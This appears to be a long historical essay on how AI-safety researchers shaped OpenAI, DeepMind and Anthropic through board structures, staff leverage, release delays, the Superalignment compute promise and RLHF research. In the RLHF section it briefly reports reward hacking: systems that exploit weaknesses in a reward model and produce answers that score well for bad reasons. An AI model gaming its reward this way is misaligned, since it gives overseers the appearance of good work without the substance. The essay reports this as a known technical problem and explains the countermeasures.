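Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and chose a different structure for their own company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. In September 2023, two months before the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust with the power to choose some of the company's directors.

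Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. None had a financial interest in the company. They included Paul Christiano, who then ran a small alignment research organisation, and Zach Robinson, interim head of the American arm of Effective Ventures. Jason Matheny, who ran the think tank RAND, had once worked at FHI. The other two, Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, led organisations that work on health and poverty in developing countries. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so Anthropic's managers chose the first group but have no formal vote on later ones.

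Anthropic's trust owns a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove directors. Its power grows over time and as the company raises money, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trustees do not run the company or approve its models. If they objected to a release, they would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. The directors of OpenAI's non-profit could overrule or dismiss the chief executive themselves.

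A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust becomes more powerful. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. Its announcement did not give the percentages, which determine how many shares are needed to block a change. If the rule required 75% of the votes, for instance, any group with slightly more than 25% could protect the trust, and if it required 90%, slightly more than 10% would be enough. The founders' own shares might therefore decide whether the trust survives a dispute with investors, though they would count against the trust if its dispute were with the founders.

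Anthropic's trust is legally weaker than OpenAI's board was in 2023, because investors have a legal way to remove its powers. Supporters can argue that this makes a crisis less likely, since angry investors would have an alternative to helping the staff leave. But the trust still has the weakness that defeated OpenAI's directors, because Anthropic's researchers could resign to follow their founders and the company gets much of its computing power from Amazon and Google.

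The trust exercised no control over Anthropic through 2023, because it did not elect a director until May 2024, when it chose Jay Kreps, the head of a software company. Someone from the field did hold an ordinary seat on the board. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before moving to Open Philanthropy, served until Kreps was appointed. Nobody has reported a vote in which he opposed the managers. He and Anthropic's founders came from the same circle and probably agreed about most things.

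The trust's later choices suggest that it doesn't reserve the board seats it fills for AI-risk researchers. In 2025 it picked Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Matheny and Christiano had left the trust by the end of April 2024. Business leaders may be better than researchers at running a board, and OpenAI's directors had suffered badly from inexperience. But business leaders may also be slower to risk a valuable company over a danger that hasn't appeared yet.

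### OpenAI after the crisis

The non-profit still controlled OpenAI after Altman's return, but in September 2024 reports emerged that he planned to end that control. The company argued that it had to restructure so that the for-profit's success could fund the non-profit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. It backed down the next spring and announced that the non-profit would continue to oversee and control the business, which would become a public benefit corporation like Anthropic (OpenAI, 2025).

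OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of two states. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the new company, and Microsoft owns 27%. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* explains that investors' returns are no longer capped. The foundation still appoints the company's directors, but when the new structure took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have to act against themselves for the foundation to discipline the company. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the foundation has control "in form", but that in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking business with a charitable shareholder.

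The foundation is also far richer than the old non-profit. OpenAI's lawyers valued the foundation's stake at about $200 billion and asked Schizer whether there was any part of the mission it couldn't afford to pursue. He answered that the foundation could have had more money if the board had done its job. Neither the lawyers nor Schizer were discussing the power to stop a dangerous model, which the directors of 2023 had valued more than money.

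Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its duties as a charity. The jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and they never got past the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was a "substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The testimony is useful to historians, but the court made no finding on whether Altman had deceived his board or whether the directors had been right to dismiss him.

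The verdict also left open whether a donor can sue when a non-profit lab turns towards profit (*Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, The Next Web). A funder such as Open Philanthropy therefore still can't be sure that a court would hear its case if a lab abandoned the purpose of a grant. State officials have a clearer right to intervene. California's attorney general obtained safety conditions from OpenAI before approving its restructuring, and these give someone outside the company a way to enforce at least part of its mission.

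OpenAI left the Charter's promise to help a safer rival out of a new set of principles in April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported. That year Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit. The field again has a seat there, five years after Karnofsky gave his up, but the company the non-profit oversees was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial, about ten times the value at which its employees were preparing to sell shares in November 2023.

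## What the people hired from the field could decide

Few of the people who moved from AI-risk research into the labs had a vote on a board. Most worked as scientists, engineers or policy advisers under managers who could overrule them. They could try to persuade those managers, and if that failed they could leave. Their numbers and rank mattered either way, because a chief executive can more safely ignore one junior employee than the head of research.

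### From institutes to labs

In 2012 most people who worked full-time on AI risk were at small institutes such as MIRI and FHI. By 2022 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together employed nearly three times as many technical safety researchers as those two institutes, according to a public headcount from that year.

| Employer | Technical safety researchers in 2022 (likely range) | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
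| DeepMind | 20 (5 to 60) | 30 |
| OpenAI | 20 (5 to 50) | 15 |
| Anthropic | 15 (5 to 40) | 40 |
| MIRI | 10 (5 to 20) | None, after its move to advocacy |
| FHI | 10 (5 to 30) | Closed |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 25 (5 to 50) | 10 |
| Redwood Research | 12 (10 to 20) | 10 |
| All organisations | 277 (99 to 558) | 620 |

The compiler of the 2022 figures relied mainly on staff pages and on asking people who worked at each place, and used LinkedIn to fill gaps. For DeepMind, the compiler also counted the people who had written publications the company tagged as safety research, and for OpenAI sorted the publications by hand. This method can include someone who helped with one safety paper and went back to other work, and miss someone who advised on safety without publishing, which helps explain why the ranges are so wide. The compiler had least confidence in the figure for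 Anthropic, where it is especially hard to say which research is not about safety.

On these figures, the three labs employed 20% of the field's technical researchers in 2022 and 14% in 2025. The labs had overtaken the old institutes, but most of the field still worked elsewhere, in universities and dozens of small new organisations. The compiler said the 2025 count might be too low for DeepMind and Anthropic. It was probably too low for universities as well, since a researcher at the Berkeley centre put its technical staff at about 18, where the count had 10. Rougher estimates put the number of full-time technical researchers worldwide at about 30 in 2017 and about 50 in 2020. Some of the growth since then may come from broader definitions.

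Safety researchers were also a small minority in companies that were hiring fast. According to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 in one year, probably 2023. If 15 of the 85 worked on technical safety, they made up 18% of the staff, and Anthropic would have needed 53 by the end of the year to keep that share. The 2025 count was only 40. In March 2026, Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working to make AI safe might still fit on one transatlantic flight.

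Pay helps to explain why people moved to the labs. MIRI's whole budget in 2017 was about $2.5 million. In 2016, OpenAI, then still a pure non-profit, paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million, according to its tax return. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) cites reports that packages for experienced AI researchers reached $10 million in 2024, four times MIRI's entire 2017 budget. Those sums were for top researchers, and an ordinary safety researcher who left an institute for a lab probably gained much less. But after 2019 they could also own a stake in OpenAI, which made it more expensive to resign or to quarrel with the company.

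### Where safety staff stood in each lab

DeepMind's technical safety team had the support of Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, but few other allies. Legg had set up the team, along with a secretive second one that worked directly on AGI, which some employees nicknamed the "danger team". Richard Ngo, who worked on the safety team, recalls in *What just happened?* that both teams were outliers because they took AGI so seriously, and that they struggled to recruit. The safety team mainly hired people without a conventional background in machine learning. When Ngo arrived in 2018, Demis Hassabis had almost all the executive power, and Legg seemed to be somewhat sidelined.

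In 2019 Jan Leike, then on the same team, gave his colleagues a talk arguing that AGI might be only about six years away. As Ngo remembers it, almost nobody at DeepMind except Legg had much sympathy for this view. The team could publish research, but it could hardly ask the company to hold back because of a danger that most of its colleagues thought remote. One safety researcher, Geoffrey Irving, did help change DeepMind's strategy around 2020, but he did so by urging it to build large language models.

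Safety staff ranked much higher at OpenAI, at least until the end of 2020. Dario Amodei ran the safety team, became the lab's research director, and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a 2026 Wall Street Journal article, also carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin describe a dispute that shows how much authority he had. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, wanted to work on the language models. Amodei didn't want him working on them, and neither did his sister Daniela, who was leading the project with the researcher Alec Radford. The Amodeis prevailed even though Altman sided with Brockman.

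Few safety researchers could have kept a founder off a lab's most important project. But Amodei owed much of his rank to that project, so OpenAI's most powerful advocate of safety also led its most successful capabilities research. When Paul Christiano argued inside the company against scaling up language models, he was opposing Amodei, who headed the safety team.

OpenAI later gave another kind of safety work a secure place. Its Safety Systems team, led by Lilian Weng, built the filters and monitoring that kept its products from producing pornography and other unwanted material. The company needed these to sell its products, so the team had less trouble justifying its work. According to *What just happened?*, most of OpenAI's alignment researchers saw the filters as a step towards guarding against much larger dangers.

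At Anthropic, former members of OpenAI's safety team ran the company. People from the field therefore had far more power there than at the other two labs, but their influence is harder to test because safety staff and managers rarely had a public disagreement in which one side had to give way.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but refused to release the full model, saying that people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or abuse. It published a version about a twelfth of the size, released larger ones in May and August, and released the full model on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

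There is good evidence that people from the field helped bring about the staged release of GPT-2. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. A year earlier, Miles Brundage of FHI had led a report on malicious uses of AI, written with people from OpenAI and other organisations, which suggested that researchers should sometimes assess the risks of their work before publishing it. Brundage then joined OpenAI's policy team, which helped plan and study the staged release. OpenAI had also warned in its 2018 Charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. It had released the first GPT model without such a delay, and most labs at the time routinely shared their models.

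Critics suspected a publicity stunt, since a model called too dangerous to release gets more attention than an ordinary research paper. OpenAI may have enjoyed the attention, as it was preparing to look for investors and announced its for-profit arm less than four weeks later. But it released the full model in November, which it would not have done if it had mainly wanted to keep a valuable model for itself.

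The field was probably responsible for most of the nine-month delay, but the delay had only a modest effect on the world. In August two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI also gave up little by waiting, because it had no product to sell in 2019. A year later it kept the much larger GPT-3 private and charged customers to use it, which again suited both safety and its business.

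### GPT-4 and ChatGPT

OpenAI had much more to lose by delaying GPT-4. The company finished training the model in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI said it had spent more than six of those months making the model safer and better aligned, with help from over 50 outside experts who looked for dangerous behaviour. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for forbidden content.

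But the safety staff were responsible for only part of the seven-month delay, because OpenAI didn't spend all of it on safety. In the same measurements, GPT-4 was also 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to give factual answers, which customers wanted too, and any company would have needed some time to turn a newly trained model into a product.

OpenAI's own documents contain better evidence of what its safety staff could not get. Before launching GPT-4, the company asked expert forecasters how it might avoid speeding up the race between labs. OpenAI reported in the system card, its published document on GPT-4's risks, that the forecasters expected a further delay of six months to help. Someone inside OpenAI had thought the question worth asking, but the company released the model without that delay. It may have had good reasons to reject the idea, since a rival could have used the time to catch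 up.

Any concessions the safety staff had won inside OpenAI did not extend to Microsoft, an investor that was allowed to use the same model. In February 2023, before OpenAI had finished testing GPT-4 and five weeks before its launch, Microsoft opened a chatbot for its search engine Bing to members of the public. It later confirmed that the chatbot had used GPT-4 all along. Ngo says that this version had not had RLHF and produced "fairly unhinged outputs".

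OpenAI also launched ChatGPT while it was still testing GPT-4. According to *Book review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, AI companies had until then been fairly cautious about releasing new models. In Mallaby's account, OpenAI abandoned this caution and rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. ChatGPT ran on a model that was weaker than GPT-4 and already available in another form, so OpenAI's safety staff may have seen less reason to object. Still, the hasty launch makes it harder to credit OpenAI's slower release of GPT-4 to a settled policy of caution.

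### Claude before ChatGPT

The rumour was about Claude, which Anthropic had trained in the spring of 2022 and decided not to release. Ngo, who is otherwise very critical of Anthropic, calls this laudable. Anthropic later released Claude on the same day as GPT-4, three and a half months after ChatGPT.

The people who made this decision came from the field and justified it with the field's arguments. Nobody has produced evidence that they had different motives, but they also had less to gain from an early launch than it now seems. Even OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to become so popular, so Anthropic's founders can't have known they were passing up the chance to own the most famous product in AI. Anthropic had fewer than 100 employees and would have struggled to serve millions of users, and its investors were in no hurry.

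A company without these beliefs would probably have tried a small launch in the summer of 2022 to attract customers and staff. If so, the field delayed Claude's release by more than six months, the longest delay in the period that had a commercial cost.

Anthropic held Claude back partly to avoid speeding up the race. If Mallaby is right about the rumour, the delay backfired, because OpenAI didn't believe Claude would stay private and sped up. Holding back a model can calm competitors only if they know about the decision and trust it. The people at OpenAI had once worked with Anthropic's founders, but by 2022 the two groups had little trust left in each other.

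### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

The usual explanation for why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI is that it was putting commerce ahead of safety. A memo Dario Amodei wrote in his last weeks there, described by Hagey and Jin, supports this. He distinguished market companies, which hope to improve the world by building and selling products, from public-good companies, which do safety research and deal with AI's wider dangers. He considered OpenAI a market company and thought the ideal company would be 75% public good and 25% market.

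The disagreement also predated OpenAI's commercial turn. In early 2016 Brockman visited the San Francisco house the Amodeis shared with Holden Karnofsky and argued that AI's makers should tell all Americans what was coming. Amodei thought it would be better to tell the government first, and Karnofsky also had doubts about broadcasting the boldest predictions. In 2017 a policy adviser hired by Amodei suggested that OpenAI could help governments coordinate. Brockman then saw a way to raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought the idea was close to treason and considered resigning.

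The same article in To Vima gives at least as much space to disputes over power and credit. In 2017 Musk demanded a list of what each of OpenAI's 60 employees had contributed, and Amodei was horrified when the company then dismissed 10% to 20% of them one by one. He felt that Altman played down his work, and was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. By 2020 Altman was accusing the Amodeis of organising complaints to the board, which they denied, and Brockman had written a long review accusing Daniela of inventing bureaucratic processes to get her own way. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* also reports personal accusations the Amodeis made against Altman, which Fortune (2025) repeated when it covered *The OpenAI Files*, a report by two watchdog groups.

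Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. By then the companies were bitter rivals, so each side had reasons to remember the split in a flattering way. But the two explanations can both be true. Amodei believed that Altman had made conflicting promises to different people, and Sutskever and Murati made a very similar complaint three years later. Someone who expects a company to build dangerous technology has to care whether its chief executive keeps his word. A colleague's vanity matters less, but it could have made every disagreement about safety harder to settle.

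### What the threat to leave could buy

Amodei more than once used the possibility that he might leave to win concessions. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman accepted, but Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him. In 2019 Amodei asked to become vice president of research, and Altman agreed, promising him as much publicity as the founders. In return Amodei agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

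These concessions were valuable to Amodei, but they settled who ran things and who got the credit. As far as the published account shows, none of them changed how OpenAI trained or released a model. At the end of 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he could not work with Brockman and wanted to report directly to the board, which would have given the lab's leading safety advocate some independence from its chief executive. They did not reach an agreement, and within weeks the Amodeis and nearly a dozen others had left.

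OpenAI seems to have changed very little in response to the departure of Anthropic's founders. It replaced the people it had lost, hiring Leike from DeepMind and Ngo in 2021, and by 2022 it again had about 20 technical safety researchers. It kept selling access to GPT-3 and took more money from Microsoft. No participant has publicly named a safety rule that OpenAI adopted because of the departures.

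People leave a company in protest to punish it or to stop taking part in what it does. The departures punished OpenAI with a serious loss of talent, but it had enough money and prestige to recover. It also lost many of the people who would have argued with Altman from inside over the next two years, while it prepared its first mass-market product. The departures had their main effect by creating a competitor whose policies other labs could copy and whose rumoured launch hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT.

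Competition for staff may have given safety researchers more power in the longer run. Lazzaro argued in 2024 that a lab's safety record was becoming a reason to choose one employer over another, and that Anthropic had gained the most from this. Before 2021, safety researchers at OpenAI who wanted to keep working on the largest language models had almost nowhere else to go. Once they had an alternative, a threat to leave became more believable.

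### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Sutskever. Its task was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Leike said on the AXRP podcast that month (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023) the goal was to solve the problem within four years, by mid-2027. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

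Many people in the field saw the promise of computing power as a great success. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a blogger called it a meaningful commitment, though he was deeply sceptical of the technical plan. One defender of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI took the promise as a sign that the grant had worked. OpenAI's other teams wanted computing power more than anything else, so the promise looked like the kind of sacrifice that sceptics had said the labs would never make.

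But the team's 20% share was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units and the team got 20 of them permanently, then with OpenAI's total doubling every year, the team would have 20 of 1,600 units by mid-2027, or 1.25%. If the total grew fourfold every year, which is closer to how fast the largest training runs were growing, the team's share would be less than 0.1%.

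The wording also left open when the team would get its computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or only 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the computing power arriving in the last year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could give the team almost nothing until 2026 and still claim to be keeping its promise.

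Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter. The team could ask for extra chips between budgets, but managers routinely turned these requests down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, which Murati and others helped to decide. The team published a paper in December 2023 on whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, but one of the six said the team had to give up more ambitious ideas.

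Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some still worked at OpenAI or feared losing their shares. None gave a figure for what the team received, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. The company could have cited a real chip shortage, since ChatGPT was so popular in November 2023 that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. That would explain why managers wanted the chips for other things. But a team most needs its reserved share when chips are scarce, so the promise of one offers little protection if urgent products always come first.

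Most of the sources said the problems got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, although one said they had existed from the beginning. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never came back to work. He had been the only member of the team with enough standing to argue successfully for its budget. As before, the authority of OpenAI's most senior safety advocate had come from his record in building powerful models, and once he lost that authority, the team had no rule or contract to rely on.

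### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes his explanation that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other parts of the company. There were about 25 of them, at most about 3% of OpenAI's staff. Goldman (2024) reported that Leike ended by telling his colleagues he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

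Many of them left instead. By August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April because he no longer trusted the leadership with AGI, estimated that about 30 people had once worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and about 16 remained. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to do almost the same job.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said they needed to keep improving their safety work. They wanted to concentrate on testing the models OpenAI was developing rather than on theories about controlling future ones. That view is defensible, and many people in the field share some of it, but adopting it meant retreating from the programme OpenAI had called vital less than a year earlier. OpenAI did not return to that programme after the resignations.

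The departures did win a change in OpenAI's exit agreements. The company had told departing employees that they would lose their shares unless they signed a promise not to criticise it. After the news site Vox revealed these terms, Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares, and that the company would change the paperwork. The victory was modest, since the change was easy for OpenAI to make and refusing would have been very embarrassing. Still, it reduced what the next unhappy employee stood to lose by leaving and explaining why.

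Staff who act together can do more than a few who resign, as OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023. The Google employees who objected to the Pentagon deal in 2026 had less leverage because they made up well under 1% of the company's workforce and no other company had offered to hire them all.

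## Whether alignment research built the labs' products

Safety researchers inside the labs seldom stopped a product, but some helped make the products good enough to sell. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn raw language models into assistants. People from the AI-risk field had developed the method as a first step towards controlling far more powerful systems, and several also pushed their labs to build larger models. If useful chatbots would have come years later without this work, the field influenced the labs more through its research than through its board seats.

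### How RLHF works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet. The resulting model writes fluently but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, the model replied with three more requests for stories.

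To fix this, developers usually begin by paying people to write good answers to sample requests, and train the model to imitate them. The model then produces two or more answers to each new request and people rank them, so nobody has to write a formula for a good answer. The developers use these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. Finally, they run the language model on thousands more requests and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

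If the reward model gives answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With scores of 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If the person prefers A, training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If they prefer B, training pushes the scores the other way, about 2.7 times as hard, because the prediction was further off.

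The reward model copies people's judgement imperfectly, and a language model trained hard enough against it will produce answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from each answer's score for drifting from the language model's starting point. The penalty is a constant multiplied by the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become. If the constant is 0.1 and training has made an answer a million times more likely, the penalty is 0.1 × 13.8, or about 1.4. An answer that scores 3 would then end up with 1.6, less than a plainer answer that scores 2 and is no more likely than before.

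### From backflips to customers' requests

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and colleagues showed that the method could work on modern systems. They cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among the sources of concern about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values. Their practical problem was that nobody knew how to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table properly.

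The researchers tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. A contractor watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, which took three to five seconds. For eight simulated robotics tasks they used 700 such choices, or less than an hour of a person's time. The system learned most of the tasks without access to the usual score, although people judged less than 1% of what it did. On some tasks it did better than a system trained on the real score. With about an hour of feedback, the researchers could also teach behaviour that had no obvious formula, such as a backflip. They had to keep collecting choices during training, because otherwise the system exploited weaknesses in the reward model.

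Christiano and colleagues used the same basic approach as papers published in 2012 and 2014, and claimed credit for scaling it up to much harder problems. The earlier work makes it more likely that somebody else would eventually have done the same. But Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He had considered starting with artificial feedback himself, until Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that results with real people would be more convincing.

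Christiano also tried the method on language models in 2017, but the models were then too weak for the results to look promising. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI that year, led a larger team that completed its first RLHF project on language in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for products.

OpenAI's alignment team used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 for the company's customers. About 40 contractors wrote answers or ranked them, four to nine at a time. The team used roughly 13,000 requests to train the model to imitate the written answers, 33,000 to train a reward model on the rankings, and 31,000 for the final stage, in which the model was trained to score well on the reward model. Most of the requests came from customers trying out earlier versions.

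The final stage of training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers' tasks, aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. They presented this as a lesson for alignment research, but any company selling access to a language model could also use it.

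### Which model InstructGPT beat

In the experiment's most famous result, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Richard Ngo uses this result in *What just happened?* to dispute Christiano's claim that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo adds in brackets that the larger model had already been through imitation training. If so, the result would be very strong evidence that RLHF was hard to replace.

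But the larger model in that comparison was plain GPT-3, without any imitation training. The result also held when the researchers put a few worked examples in GPT-3's prompt. They also trained a 175-billion-parameter model by imitation and used it as the baseline in the chart Ngo relied on, which shows how often every other model beat it. They did not claim that the small InstructGPT had beaten it.

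The same experiment contains better evidence for Ngo's argument. The contractors also compared the largest InstructGPT with other versions of GPT-3 of the same size:

| Version of GPT-3 | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained to imitate contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
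| GPT-3 trained on T0, another such collection | 79% |

The 73% figure is the one that bears on Christiano's claim, because it measures what the reward model and the final stage added to imitation. Under the preference formula, 73% corresponds to a gap of about 1 point, and 85% to a gap of about 1.7. So imitation provided perhaps two-fifths of the improvement over plain GPT-3, and the rest of the process provided the other three-fifths. This split is rough. The figures in the table put the imitation model about level with prompted GPT-3, though Ouyang and colleagues found it better overall.

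Beth Barnes, another researcher, suggested to Ngo that InstructGPT did well partly because it was trained on the preferences of the people who then judged it. OpenAI had checked for this with a separate group of contractors who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But these contractors came from the same hiring platforms, and people paid to compare answers may not want the same things as the public.

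### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

Alignment research is linked to ChatGPT partly through WebGPT, a system that let GPT models browse the internet. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had developed the training algorithm behind InstructGPT, was working on WebGPT in 2021. Ngo, then a colleague, remembers him arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. This argument attracted several researchers who wanted to work on alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders.

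WebGPT already had a question-and-answer format and RLHF training. Its browsing was unreliable, and according to *What just happened?* a researcher on the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo believes ChatGPT also inherited much of WebGPT's code. His account relies partly on memory and partly on an unnamed colleague, but the public record supports some of it. Schulman, Hilton and Wu co-authored both the WebGPT and InstructGPT papers, so the same small group worked on ChatGPT's two main sources.

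People who wanted to make AI safe helped build ChatGPT, the product that made OpenAI famous. They also helped create the demand for larger models that OpenAI depended on.

### Larger models at OpenAI

Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with", one strong enough to have a real conversation about human values. GPT-1, which was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, was too limited for this. Amodei and other safety researchers worked with Radford on a series of larger models that ended with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

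Irving has described the same motive more bluntly. In Sebastian Mallaby's account, quoted in *What just happened?*, Irving says his team struggled for a while to get language models to obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Christiano, who also worked on RLHF, was opposed.

Amodei pushed to scale up much further with GPT-3. Microsoft was about to supply OpenAI with 10,000 of the most powerful chips then available, at a time when universities considered ten a luxury. Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 at once for a single model. Some colleagues doubted that this would work, and others argued for increasing the size more gradually. Amodei replied that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, so that it would have a lead and time to work on safety.

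Amodei's enthusiasm was one of several reasons OpenAI built larger language models. Sutskever wanted to test his own belief in scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman favoured the biggest attempt OpenAI could make. Without Amodei, OpenAI would probably still have built larger models, but perhaps in smaller steps.

Safety researchers wanted bigger language models for their experiments, and these models also helped OpenAI pay for the computing to train even bigger ones. When Microsoft was considering its first investment in OpenAI, Bill Gates was unimpressed by the lab's video-game and robotics research. In April 2019 OpenAI's researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, and Hao writes that this overcame his doubts just enough for the $1 billion deal to go ahead.

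### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind was slower to take up language models, because the few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed that an intelligent system needed some kind of body. One team worked on a virtual world called Gaia, where simulated creatures would hunt and eat each other and perhaps evolve intelligence. DeepMind paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2.

Irving joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019 and argued that language already contains much of what people have learned by living in the physical world. Mallaby writes that Irving knew OpenAI had built models more than ten times larger than GPT-2 but could not tell his new colleagues. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.

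The researchers presented Sparrow as alignment work, but Ngo considers it important to the later development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, has said he expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but the team tried it and it worked. He said that the raw models were not very interesting to talk to, and that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". His account is good evidence of influence because he had believed in a different approach and had no obvious reason to flatter the field.

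Even without Irving, DeepMind would probably have turned to language models after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers in June 2020. Hao reports that GPT-3 helped persuade DeepMind to put more resources into them, so Irving may have brought the change forward by only six months to a year. But he had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, and DeepMind might have taken longer to turn its model into a chatbot without him.

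Anthropic's founders treated building an assistant as alignment research from the beginning. In their first paper, *A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment*, they set out to train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. OpenAI's team borrowed these three terms for InstructGPT. In a later paper, Anthropic described training such an assistant with RLHF, much as OpenAI and DeepMind did.

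Ngo objects that Anthropic had to create an assistant before it could make one safer, and that it then described building Claude's predecessor as a direct attack on the alignment problem. Anthropic's researchers had argued that earlier alignment work was mostly narrow or speculative, and that large language models finally allowed them to study the problem directly. Both descriptions can be accurate, because researchers could learn about alignment from the same experiment that gave the company something to sell.

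Anthropic's papers probably did little to speed up the arrival of the first popular chatbot, since OpenAI already had RLHF and released ChatGPT before Anthropic released Claude. They had more effect on how soon the second and third good chatbots followed.

### How much later a chatbot would have come

Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was not yet very important to the companies' profits, because "imitation learning works nearly as well". He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He believed people would have noticed anyway by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, three and a half months after ChatGPT.

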